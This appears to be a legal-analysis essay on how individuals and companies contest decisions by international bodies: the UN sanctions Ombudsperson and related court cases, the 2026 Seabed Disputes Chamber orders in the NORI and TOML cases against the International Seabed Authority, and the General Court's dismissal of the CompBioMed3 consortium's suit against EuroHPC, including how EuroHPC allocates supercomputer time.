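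The EU's Court of Justice dealt with secret evidence in its 2013 Kadi judgment. It held that the EU must tell a listed person the reasons for the listing and consider the reply carefully. If the person then sues, the EU must prove at least one reason that is sufficient on its own to justify the listing. It does not have to produce its whole file, but the judges will base their decision on what it does produce.

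Judges examine evidence even when the authorities claim it is secret, and decide whether there is a good reason to withhold it from the plaintiff. If there is none and the authorities still refuse to disclose it, the judges disregard the evidence. If the reason is good, they look for a compromise, such as giving the plaintiff a summary, and may give the evidence less weight because the plaintiff could not answer it fully.

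The judges in Kadi's case had no secret file to examine, because the governments behind the listing had not given the Commission their evidence. The Commission had only the UN's summary. The judges found one allegation, about firms in Albania that had supposedly passed money to extremists, too vague to answer because it did not name the firms or give dates. Other allegations were specific enough, including one that planning for an attack on an American facility may have taken place at a Sarajevo bank in which Kadi held shares. But he had answered these in detail, and the EU had nothing to rebut him with. None of the allegations could justify the freeze.

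This result troubled governments because a listing based on sound intelligence could fail in Europe just because another country refused to share that intelligence. In 2015 the EU's General Court adopted rules that let it receive security material without showing it to the other side, but these rules cannot help an authority that never receives the material. The Court of Justice's position seems right, because otherwise a government could freeze someone's property indefinitely on an accusation that no independent person had tested. The Ombudsperson may see more intelligence than the judges did, but gives the petitioner a less complete hearing. In the same judgment, the Court of Justice held that the UN's procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection, even after the changes of 2009 and 2011.

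### An independent office on a consultant's contract

Part of the dispute over the Ombudsperson's independence concerns the terms of employment. Staff tribunals protect a UN employee's contract, and the World Bank's new complaints chief has a fixed five-year term. The Ombudsperson, by contrast, works as a consultant, and by early 2025 the UN was too short of cash to guarantee funding for longer periods. Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff, but he thought its measures had not given the office full autonomy. He also reminded governments not to "influence or coax" him toward a particular outcome.

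Lack of money has affected cases directly. In one case, the UN could not pay for the Ombudsperson's trip, so he had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and a character witness. The committee allowed two more months, and the trip eventually went ahead. Slow translation has also delayed reports. The petitioner's assets stay frozen during such delays.

Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective 1 October, to give the UN time to find a successor. Gaps had occurred before. His predecessor served until 2021, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council's Ombudsperson* (2022). Malanjum took office at the end of February 2022 and could not move to New York until April, according to his *Open Briefing to Member States* (Malanjum, 2022). The office has no deputy to fill in during a gap. Its current mandate runs until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations'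 *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), and the office can continue after that only if the Council renews it.

None of this proves that governments have improperly influenced a recommendation. The mix of refusals and removals suggests that the office does not simply serve one side. But most litigants would doubt the independence of a judge whose contract and travel money depended on the defendant, and the petitioner here cannot appeal.

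### Removal by diplomacy

Governments can also remove names from the list without a petition, as they did in the most prominent recent removals. In November 2025 the UN delisted Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former insurgent commander whose forces had overthrown the country's government in December 2024. On 27 February 2026 the committee removed his former group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which it had listed as Al-Nusrah Front.

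The United States had pressed for the group's removal from the sanctions list so that Syria's new authorities could govern and attract money for reconstruction, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list* (2026). China objected at first. Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told Massoud that the delisting gave China leverage over Syria's policy toward Uighur militants. When the group was removed, its entry still described it as aligned with Al-Qaida, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2026).

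There may have been good diplomatic reasons for this decision, but it also shows that a listing can end because it has become inconvenient, regardless of the evidence for it. A petitioner with no government to lobby for them cannot get delisted this way.

The committee also reviews its entries periodically, but it has been slow to remove even those that no longer serve any purpose. In May 2026 it removed seven entries, some for people who had reportedly died, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). One was for a man reportedly killed by a drone in October 2012. Another was for a man born in 1930, whom the committee listed in 2001 and kept on the list after reviews in 2010, 2019 and 2022.

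### The focal point for everyone else

People on the Security Council's other sanctions lists, which concern particular countries or conflicts, cannot go to the Ombudsperson. They can send a removal request to the focal point, an office the Council set up in 2006. Under the original procedure, the focal point passed the request to the governments concerned and told the petitioner the result, but did not investigate or make a recommendation. A request failed if no government took it up.

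In July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2744, drafted by Malta and the United States, to strengthen the focal point's mandate. It also revived a working group on sanctions that was active between 2000 and 2006, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024). The United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting to Receive Requests* (2024) records that the Council told its other sanctions committees to revise their guidelines to match. The new focal point can collect information and deal with the petitioner more directly. But it still lacks the power that makes the Ombudsperson effective, which is to issue a recommendation that ends the sanctions unless every committee member rejects it.

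The new procedure was also slow to start. It applies only once the Secretary-General has appointed a new focal point in consultation with the working group. In May 2025, ten months after the vote, a UN web page for petitioners still described the appointment as a future step.

National courts therefore matter even more to people on these lists. Khalaf Al-Dulimi was on the Iraq list because the UN considered him a former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services. When Switzerland moved to confiscate his assets, its highest court held that it could check only whether his name was on the list, not whether it belonged there. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated his right of access to a court, because Swiss judges had to be able to ensure that the listing was not arbitrary. That standard of review was much lighter than the one the EU applied to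 Kadi, which required proof of at least one allegation, but it was more than the focal point could offer.

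## Mining firms against the International Seabed Authority

The treaty that created the International Seabed Authority lets companies that explore the deep seabed take the Authority itself to an international court, whereas people on a UN sanctions list cannot sue the Security Council and sue a government or the EU instead. Nobody used this right for more than thirty years, until two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian deep-sea mining firm, filed the first cases in June 2026.

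### Contracts and sponsors

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of humankind. The Authority manages them from Kingston, Jamaica. Its Council of 36 member states approves contracts on the advice of the Legal and Technical Commission, a smaller body of experts.

A company can apply only if a state that has joined the Convention sponsors it, and the company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* explains that the sponsor is then responsible for making sure the company complies with international law. The Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). The Metals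 Company owns both.

NORI signed its contract in July 2011 and TOML in January 2012, each for 15 years. Each company may explore about 75,000 square kilometers of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, for polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of rock rich in copper, manganese and nickel. The contracts keep the Authority's other contractors out of these areas, but they do not give the companies ownership of the nodules or let them start mining. Until the Council finishes the rules for commercial mining, a contractor's main asset is its contract. The Authority has been drafting those rules since 2014, and in July 2026 the Council again failed to finish them, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

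### Who can sue, and about what

The Seabed Disputes Chamber has eleven judges and belongs to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Article 187 of the Convention lists the disputes it can hear. States can sue the Authority there for breaking the Convention's seabed rules. A contractor can sue over the meaning or application of its contract. It can also sue over acts or omissions of the Authority that relate to activities on the international seabed and either target the contractor or directly affect its legitimate interests.

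Article 187(d) also lets an applicant without a contract challenge a refusal, or raise a legal issue from the negotiations, if a state has sponsored it and it has given the required undertakings and paid the application fee. Few international organizations give rejected applicants a comparable right, and a company that loses a UN tender cannot take its case to a judge. No refused applicant has used Article 187(d), so it is unclear how much of a refusal the judges would examine. Environmental groups and fishing communities cannot sue the Authority under any part of Article 187.

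Under Article 189, the judges have no jurisdiction over the Authority's use of its discretionary powers in accordance with the Convention, and they may "in no case" substitute their discretion for the Authority's. They cannot declare one of its rules invalid, but they can decide whether applying a rule in a particular case breaches a contract or the Convention. They can also decide whether the Authority has exceeded or misused its powers, and whether it owes damages or another remedy.

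If the Council rejected a company's application because the Commission considered its environmental plan inadequate, the judges could not decide for themselves that the plan was good enough. They could probably intervene if the Council had rejected the application to punish the company's sponsor over an unrelated dispute, or had applied a rule meant for a different mineral. The EU courts can go somewhat further, because they also check discretionary decisions for manifest errors.

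### A second application in Washington

The United States has never joined the Convention. A 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up these permits, and that month another subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied for one.

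The Metals Company's first application covered roughly 25,000 square kilometers. In 2026 the company filed a new one for about 65,000, and NOAA later found that it met all the requirements for review, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Antsygina reports in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the areas in the American application overlap substantially with those of NORI and TOML. The Metals Company therefore holds exclusive exploration rights from the Authority while asking the United States, which is not a member of the Authority, for permission to mine much of the same seabed.

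The Authority has no power over NOAA, but it has contracts with the two sister companies. The inquiry that led to the lawsuits was largely a response to the group's American plans, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026).

### Three questions and no explanation

In July 2025 the Council asked the Commission to look into contractors that might be breaking their obligations, including the duty to act in accordance with the multilateral legal framework of the Convention. According to ITLOS's order in *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. v. International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority's Secretary-General sent questions to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all of them answered that nothing had put them at risk of breaching their contracts. NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors in this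 way.

The Commission then picked out two contractors, NORI and TOML, for "specific attention". On 16 March the Secretary-General sent them three further questions, with answers due by 31 May. NORI had to state whether it had done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate seabed resources outside the Convention. It also had to state whether it had done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights under the contract, and whether any of this involved sharing exploration data with outsiders.

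Antsygina thinks the real target of these questions is fairly obvious. The question about data may be the most awkward for the companies. The Metals Company USA based its application on more than a decade of environmental studies and offshore engineering by the group and its partners, and some of that work presumably took place in the two contract areas.

On 19 March the Council told the Commission to ensure due process, transparency and fairness "at every stage" of the inquiry. A month later NORI asked what procedure the Commission would follow and what legal basis its questions had. The Commission's chair replied on 13 May that she could not take a position until the members had met and discussed the matter. Their next meeting began on 29 June, four weeks after the deadline for NORI's answers. The strongest part of the company's complaint is that it would have had to answer before the Commission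 could explain what it was asking and why.

NORI and TOML gave notice of a dispute on 18 May and asked for talks within ten days. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of the proceedings pending before the International Tribunal* (2026), the Secretary-General welcomed the idea of talks but wanted a legal assessment first. The companies filed their cases on 5 June. The Authority later moved the deadline to 5 July and offered to meet on 29 and 30 June, just before the court hearing, but the companies declined.

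### What each side asked for

NORI wants the Chamber to declare that the Authority singled it out without a lawful procedure and broke its contractual duty to act in good faith. It also wants the Chamber to order the Authority to make no findings against NORI until the Authority has disclosed its criteria and evidence and given NORI a real chance to respond. NORI has not asked for damages.

Because a final judgment could take years, both companies also asked the Chamber for provisional (interim) measures to suspend the inquiry and keep the Commission from issuing any findings until the case ended. NORI also wanted to prevent the inquiry from influencing the Authority's decision on a five-year extension of its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. TOML's contract had longer to run, and ITLOS's *Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. v. International Seabed Authority* (2026) lists no such request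 from the company.

The Authority asked the Chamber to reject all of the companies' claims and order them to pay its costs. It argued that the lawsuits were premature because it had established no facts and made no recommendations. It said it had only sent questions in a private letter, and that only the Council, not the Commission, could affect a contractor's rights. It also argued that choosing whom to question, and about what, was an exercise of discretion, which Article 189 barred the Chamber from reviewing.

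An early attempt to protect NORI nearly caused it to lose its contract. On 29 June, at the companies' request, the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid any step that might hinder a later order. The Authority took this to cover the extension too, and advised the Commission to stop considering NORI's application about three weeks before the contract was due to expire. Because a pause so close to expiry could do as much harm as a refusal, NORI had to ask the Chamber to confirm that the president's call did not prevent an extension. The Commission resumed work on the application before the judges answered, and NORI withdrew its request.

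Nauru supported NORI at the hearing on 2 and 3 July. The Authority had asked the Chamber to leave Nauru out of this stage, but the judges held that the Convention gives a sponsoring state the right to take part. Tonga made no statement for TOML.

### Due process and discretion

The Chamber ruled on 18 July, about six weeks after the companies filed. It could order provisional measures without deciding who was right, but it had to find that it appeared to have jurisdiction, that the companies' claimed rights were plausible, and that those rights faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

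NORI's main obstacle was Article 189, which bars the judges from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion. NORI conceded that the Authority has discretion to request information and to single out a contractor, but argued that it has no discretion to ignore due process when it does so. The judges agreed, holding in paragraph 132 of the NORI order that the Authority's duty to respect due process is "extraneous" to its use of discretion, so Article 189 does not bar them from reviewing whether it met that duty. They also said they would not judge how the Authority assesses compliance or extensions, let alone make those assessments themselves.

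This distinction works well when the Authority has skipped a step its own rules require, but it is less clear when the dispute is about how much process a contractor should get. An investigator who must reveal the whole file before asking any questions may never get a candid answer, so someone has to decide when to disclose it. The judges dealt with this partly by relying on the Authority's own documents. A 2024 Commission paper calls it an "elementary due process requirement" that contractors know in advance what penalties they may face. With such texts, the Chamber could hold the Authority to standards it had already accepted, although the two sides disagree about whether the 2024 paper governs this inquiry.

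The judges also cited a report in which the Secretary-General recognized an inherent conflict of interest when the same body approves contracts and polices them. The Commission was advising on NORI's extension while investigating the company's conduct.

The Authority had argued that NORI risked losing only revenue, which money can replace. The judges answered in paragraph 197 that a lost opportunity to take part effectively in a decision "cannot ordinarily be remedied" afterwards. This reasoning is convincing because a company that hears the case against it only after the Commission has formed its views must persuade the Commission to change them. The Authority had promised the Chamber that it would respect due process, but the judges found its assurances too general because the Authority still had not answered NORI's request for clarification.

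The measures were modest. The Authority must follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension procedure. It must give NORI the relevant information about the inquiry's procedure and questions, so that NORI can answer meaningfully and within a reasonable time. Both sides must cooperate and avoid aggravating the dispute, and each pays its own costs. TOML received the same protection for the inquiry, according to OGEL's *Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd v International Seabed Authority* (2026). All decisions were unanimous.

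The judges did not suspend the inquiry or forbid the Commission from making findings. They also did not list the documents the Authority must hand over or set a deadline, so a new dispute could arise over whether the Authority has done enough.

Each side described the orders correctly but emphasized the part it favored. The Metals Company welcomed them in an announcement that Ocean News published as *Tribunal Rules ISA Must Honor TMC Contractor Rights in Seabed Dispute*, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) stressed that the Chamber had refused to halt the investigation.

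### An extension two days later

The Commission found that NORI's application for an extension met the criteria, as did applications from a German federal institute and a Chinese association, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight*. The Council approved NORI's extension on 20 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026), and the contract now runs until July 2031.

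Antsygina thinks the Chamber helped NORI indirectly, by requiring the Authority to keep the extension separate from the inquiry. Since the inquiry had found nothing so far, the Council had no finding to hold against the company. But the lawsuit itself probably helped NORI more than the orders did, because the Authority formally promised this separation at the hearing in early July, and the Commission's session was due to end on 10 July, eight days before the judges ruled.

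Greenpeace International (2026) accused the Council of rewarding The Metals Company and criticised it for setting no clear deadline for the inquiry. Greenpeace also pointed out that the Chamber had neither ordered an extension nor found that the Authority had violated NORI's rights. According to the Pacific news service PINA, Nauru's government called for seabed governance that is fair, transparent and workable, particularly for small island states.

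Both sides had to report to the Chamber by 31 August on how they were complying with the orders. Neither report appears to be public. After the ruling, the International Seabed Authority said it would continue to carry out its mandate and abide by its obligations. It does not seem to have announced any result of the inquiry since.

TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, and at the time of Antsygina's analysis the Council had not considered an extension. The Council met in March and July in 2026, and if it keeps to a similar calendar, the contract will expire before the next meeting. NORI told the judges that the Authority's procedures treat a contract in this situation as extended until the Council can meet and approve the Commission's report. But the Authority warned in July that NORI's contract would expire if the Commission did not take up the application in time. The Chamber never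 had to settle this disagreement for NORI, but it may soon matter for TOML.

### A gain for contractors and a useful tactic

Several lawyers regard the orders as a lasting gain for fair procedure. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, argues that they preserve the Authority's supervisory role while adding safeguards to it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes them as the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion while a case is pending. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), says their practical value is that contractors can now go to court during an investigation instead of waiting for the final decision. The firm overstates the ruling when it says that the Chamber confirmed its jurisdiction.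 The judges found only that they appeared to have it, and they could still decide otherwise.

Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the lawsuits a "distraction tactic" meant to divert attention from the group's American plans. Antsygina finds this explanation incomplete, arguing that a unanimous ruling that benefits all contractors is hard to reconcile with a purely tactical lawsuit. She accepts that the cases also occupy the Authority's staff and support a story of unfair treatment that may make the American route look more legitimate.

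The unanimity shows that the companies had a serious legal argument, but it is little evidence of why they sued. A company can have a good claim and bring it mainly to gain time. The motive also matters less than critics suggest. Due process would offer little protection if an organization could withhold it from anyone it suspected of disloyalty, so the Authority should explain its questions even to a contractor it distrusts.

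The stronger criticism is that the group benefits from staying in the system while it prepares to leave. Its contracts keep other contractors away from the areas, and the American application offers a way to mine there without the Authority's approval. That alternative gives the group much more bargaining power than a company that depends entirely on the Authority. The Authority can suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and willful violations, but it would then lose its direct hold over the group, which could continue with only an American permit. If the Authority does nothing, other contractors may conclude that they too can keep their exclusive rights while seeking a national license.

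Leaving the Authority's system has drawbacks, though. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental impacts, even though it never joined the Convention. Sediment stirred up by mining would also drift beyond the boundaries of an American license. On this view, a state that licenses mining outside the Authority takes on more of the legal responsibility for the damage. The Metals Company also needs partners from countries that belong to the Authority. Greenpeace names Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore company that has agreed to supply the technology for the American project. Governments can pressure such firms even if they have no influence over NOAA.

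State sponsorship gives the Authority only limited help in controlling contractors. Nauru is supposed to make sure NORI follows the rules, but it appeared in Hamburg on the company's side. It had also revised its sponsorship agreement with NORI in May 2025, about a month after the American application. Greenpeace interprets the new terms as preparation for mining outside the Convention. A small state that hopes to earn income from a single contractor has a reason to be lenient with it.

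### What the merits must decide

The judges must first decide whether Article 189 allows the case. They must then decide whether the Authority treated the companies unlawfully when it singled them out and sent the March questions. This depends partly on whether the Commission should have followed its 2024 procedure, as NORI maintains, or could use a separate one based on the Council's 2025 decision. The judges must also decide how much a contractor is entitled to know at such an early stage, which the July orders mostly left open.

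NORI maintains that its lawsuit is not about whether it and TOML broke their contracts. The two companies are legally separate from the American subsidiary, so to prove a breach the Authority would need to show a connection between their conduct and the application in Washington, such as shared data. In a declaration attached to the order, Judge Kittichaisaree thought the Chamber might consider at the merits stage whether the companies were misusing their separate legal identities to evade the Convention. The other judges did not join the declaration. The companies' claims concern only procedure, so the Chamber could rule on them without deciding that question.

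The inquiry continues if NORI loses, and even if NORI wins, the Authority could repeat it with better explanations and still find against the company. Nauru has permission to file a written statement on the merits, but the Chamber does not appear to have announced a hearing date. NOAA is moving faster, and The Metals Company expects it to decide on the American license and permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

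## A research consortium against Europe's supercomputing body

A mining company can go to court if the International Seabed Authority refuses it a contract, but no rejected applicant has yet done so. EU judges regularly decide lawsuits by rejected applicants. In February 2026 they ruled against three members of a biomedical research consortium. The three had sued the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which allocates time on Europe's public supercomputers, over a failed application.

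EuroHPC had refused the consortium a grant to develop software, not time on its machines. EU courts would probably examine a refusal of machine time in much the same way, so the ruling also matters to anyone who wants shared computing power.

### An EU body that shares out computing time

EuroHPC buys supercomputers, funds research on the software that runs on them, and gives researchers, companies and public authorities time on the machines. It has existed since 2018 and has its seat in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, 36 participating states and three private members, according to Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. The private members are associations from the computing field.

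EuroHPC JU increasingly serves AI developers. It counts 19 "AI Factories" in 16 European countries. These supercomputing centers offer developers machine time, data and technical help. In its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), EuroHPC JU expected the largest to have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each.

EuroHPC controls only part of the computing time on these machines. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU's share of the time depends on how much it paid toward the machine, up to half for the most powerful supercomputers and 35 percent for mid-range ones. The countries that host a machine get the rest. Public-sector users pay nothing for the EU's share, and small firms can often use it free for their own innovation projects. Companies that use it for commercial purposes pay market prices and can have at most a fifth of the EU's share.

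EuroHPC is an EU body created by an EU regulation, so it answers to the EU courts. An ordinary treaty organization answers to an outside court only if governments have agreed on one. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any person or company ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to them. EuroHPC has the EU's privileges and immunities, but a rejected applicant can sue it in Luxembourg without a waiver or a government's help. EuroHPC must also pay for damage its staff cause in the course of their duties.

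### A score of 8 out of 15

In January 2022 EuroHPC invited proposals for Centres of Excellence, research groups that would adapt scientific software to exascale computers, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second. That April an eleven-member consortium coordinated by the University of Amsterdam proposed CompBioMed3, the third phase of an existing EU-funded center for computational biomedicine. Its ultimate aim was a realistic digital simulation of the human body.

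Experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria. To qualify for funding, a proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. The General Court (2026) recounts that CompBioMed3 received 2.5 for excellence, 3 for impact and 2.5 for the quality and efficiency of its implementation, a total of 8. Raising the two failing scores to 3 would have brought the total to 9, still one point short. EuroHPC refused the grant on 11 August 2022.

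The experts objected mainly that the proposal did not convincingly explain why it needed an exascale machine. They thought significant parts of the work concerned high-throughput computing, which usually means running many separate jobs rather than one large calculation. They also called the performance indicators generic and thought a center with a medical focus should involve more hospital and medical scientists.

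The grant was for software, but losing it may also have made supercomputer time harder to get. The preamble to EuroHPC's regulation lists Centres of Excellence among the strategic projects that can receive free time without an open call. EU-funded research projects also get priority, without further evaluation, when they apply for time under EuroHPC's scheme for AI in science.

### Three members out of eleven

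The three members that sued were the small German company Radical-Consulting, the Dutch company Surf, and the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in Munich. The University of Amsterdam did not join them.

EuroHPC argued that the three plaintiffs had no standing. It had sent its decisions to the coordinator, and most of the consortium had not objected. It also pointed out that the call required partners from at least three countries, while the plaintiffs came from two and could not have carried out the project alone.

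The judges rejected all of this. Because the consortium had no legal personality, EuroHPC's decisions were legally addressed to each member of the consortium, and each could sue in its own name. The members also had an interest in annulment, because it would benefit the whole consortium and give the proposal another chance of selection or, failing that, could support a claim for damages. They did not have to show that they would have had a genuine chance of winning the grant without the alleged errors.

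This part of the ruling is valuable for researchers because a coordinator that hopes for more grants from EuroHPC may be reluctant to sue it, and eleven institutions will rarely agree on a lawsuit. EuroHPC warned that small minorities could now disrupt its work. The judges answered that EuroHPC's approach would deprive members of their individual right to go to court.

### Why the experts' assessment stood

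EU judges review the scientific assessment of a grant proposal only for manifest error. They also check whether the funding body followed its procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and used its powers for their proper purpose. To prove a manifest error, an applicant needs enough evidence to make the experts' assessment implausible. The court had used the same test in October 2025 in another case about a refused grant. The legal database Lexploria reproduces that case.

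The dispute over exascale computing shows how demanding this test is. The consortium planned to run some of its software as large collections of linked tasks, which the plaintiffs said was a recognized way to use an exascale machine. They noted that Frontier, the world's first exascale supercomputer, worked partly this way, and that EuroHPC had funded other projects with similar methods. EuroHPC did not deny that the method could work, but its experts had objected that this proposal did not show why it needed so much computing power. The judges held that evidence about the method in general did not make that objection implausible.

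The plaintiffs also listed 13 performance indicators that they considered specific, but did not explain how the indicators would measure progress toward exascale. The experts' view that the indicators were generic therefore stood.

Besides facing a limited standard of review, the plaintiffs argued their case imprecisely. Several times they referred the judges to pages of the proposal without identifying the passages that answered the experts' criticism. They said that the consortium was already running several of its programs on Frontier, but did not say which ones. The court refused to search the annexes for evidence on their behalf. A more precise case might have done better on some of these points, but it probably would not have won on all of them.

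Because a proposal had to score at least 3 on every criterion, one valid ground for a failing score was enough to support the refusal. Once the judges had upheld the assessment of excellence, they did not examine the alleged errors on impact and implementation. This is logical, since correcting those scores could not have saved the proposal. But it also means that experts can make a serious mistake on one criterion without a court reviewing it if the applicant also failed another.

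The plaintiffs also complained about the quality of the reasons they were given, a type of complaint that has helped losing bidders for EU contracts. The court found the evaluation report concise but clear. It added that the plaintiffs had been able to challenge the experts' conclusions in detail, which suggested that they had understood the report.

### Rival proposals behind closed doors

The three plaintiffs argued that EuroHPC had treated successful applicants more generously. To prove unequal treatment, an applicant must show that its situation was comparable to that of the others. The judges held that the plaintiffs had only asserted this, because they quoted from the evaluations of winning proposals without describing those proposals or showing that they were equivalent to CompBioMed3.

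The consortium first asked for EuroHPC's documents on the call for proposals in July 2022, and EuroHPC refused in September. In October, after a second request, it released full statistics on the call and parts of other documents, including the experts' reports on rival proposals. It withheld the proposals themselves, partly to protect the rivals' commercial interests.

This secrecy is justified because a research proposal may contain unpublished ideas that competitors could copy. But the court's rule about proof makes the secrecy harder on a rejected applicant, who has to compare its proposal with others it cannot read. EU judges can examine secret evidence themselves, as they do in sanctions cases, but here they decided the issue on the burden of proof, without comparing the proposals. A confidential comparison by the judges or an independent expert would have tested the claim more fairly,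 although it would have taken time and drawn the court further into scientific questions.

### An internal review of procedure only

Before going to court, the consortium asked EuroHPC to review the evaluation. Article 30 of the regulation on Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding program, lets applicants request such a review, but only of the "procedural aspects" of the evaluation, not the merits of the proposal. An applicant could presumably request one if an evaluator had a conflict of interest or the panel skipped a required step.

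The consortium filed its request on 9 September 2022. It argued that the experts had made factual errors, ignored parts of the proposal, given inadequate reasons and applied criteria not announced in the call. In December, after reading the released documents, it added the complaint about unequal treatment. EuroHPC rejected the request on 4 April 2023.

The court agreed with EuroHPC that all these complaints, including the one about unannounced criteria, concerned the merits. The plaintiffs reasonably answered that, under the EU's own online manual, applicants could raise factual errors and manifest errors of assessment in such a review. The judges replied that the manual was not binding and could not extend a procedure that the regulation had limited.

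Elsewhere in the same case, the court had used non-binding guidance against the plaintiffs. They objected that the call had not asked them to explain open science (the sharing of research methods and results) in relation to data management. The court relied partly on the Horizon Europe program guide, which told applicants to cover data management. It acknowledged that the guide was not binding either, but treated it as part of the call's context.

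The two rulings are legally consistent, because a guide can help explain a broad criterion but a manual cannot override a regulation. The result is still unfair to applicants, who lose points if they neglect the guidance but cannot rely on it when it describes a fuller review than the regulation allows. The EU could easily fix this by correcting the manual, or by amending the regulation to let reviewers also correct plain factual errors. The second option would be more useful, since an internal reviewer can check whether a proposal contains a table much faster and more cheaply than a court can.

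The General Court dismissed the case on 4 February 2026, almost three and a half years after the refusal. Neither side had asked for a hearing, so the judges decided on the written arguments alone. They ordered the three members to pay EuroHPC's costs as well as their own. The members could have appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law within about two months, but there is no sign that they did.

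EuroHPC had meanwhile issued a later call that, according to the plaintiffs, accepted their preferred method as a route to exascale. In June 2026 its Governing Board approved a ranking list for another round of Centres of Excellence, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. Even if the plaintiffs had won in February, they would have reopened a 2022 competition whose winners had already been working for years.

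### How EuroHPC allocates machine time

Applicants for machine time go through a different procedure. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (National Competence Centre in HPC, 2025) lists allocation sizes and usual waiting times. A GPU hour is an hour on one of the chips that do most AI computing, and a node hour is an hour on a whole server, which may contain several such chips.

| Access mode | Main users | Allocation | Selection | Decision |
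|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and start-ups new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU hours | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Firms with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | Technical check | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours | Expert panel | 2 weeks after the deadline |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and firms in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | Technical and scientific review | 1 month after the deadline |
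| Regular | Large projects in any field | 20,000 to 1.8 million node hours | Technical and scientific review | 4 months after the deadline |
| Extreme Scale | The largest projects | 100,000 to 3 million node hours | Technical and scientific review | 6 months after the deadline |

The first three modes can use up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of machine time, and AI for Science up to 25 percent. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers access without competitive selection, so a start-up that is eligible and technically ready should get its hours. For the Regular and Extreme Scale modes, experts assess the proposals and the Governing Board approves the winners.

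AI for Science falls between the two approaches. The terms of an earlier AI call (EuroHPC JU, 2024) set the same minimum scores that CompBioMed3 missed. Proposals that passed received computing time in order of arrival until the machines were full. *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (EuroHPC JU, 2025) keeps the three criteria and the first-come, first-served rule. The rule is a simple way to avoid ranking strong projects against each other, but a good proposal can fail because it arrived a day too late, which has little to do with its scientific value.

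EuroHPC's pages on these calls do not give acceptance rates, so applicants cannot tell from them how often it refuses computing time, or whether it mostly does so because applications score too low or because its machines are full.

### After a refusal of machine time

Applying again is usually the most practical response to a rejection, as EuroHPC advised in its 2024 terms. Firms can apply for Playground and Fast Lane at any time, and Large Scale has two deadlines a month, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ on AI Factories. AI for Science had six deadlines in 2026, so researchers who failed in one round could normally revise their proposal and get a second decision within a few months.

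Applicants for the largest allocations wait much longer. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists two Extreme Scale deadlines for the year, 4 May and 19 October, with decisions within six months. A team refused in the May round might not have learned this until early November, after the October deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that EuroHPC published its board's approval of one round, probably the May one, on 17 November.

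The call pages and FAQs do not mention an appeal. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains who may apply and how, but not how to contest the result. EuroHPC sets the detailed conditions in its Access Policy and in each call's terms of reference, so a rejected applicant can check both for an internal review procedure. The review that the CompBioMed3 consortium used falls under the Horizon Europe funding rules and does not automatically cover computing time.

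EuroHPC's regulation expressly allows complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. A complaint costs nothing and does not require a lawyer. It suits cases where EuroHPC ignored a message, gave no reasons or applied the wrong deadline. But the Ombudsman can only recommend a solution. The right to complain is also limited to EU citizens and people or organizations based in the EU. A university in Türkiye can apply for time on some of the machines but cannot complain to the Ombudsman if EuroHPC refuses.

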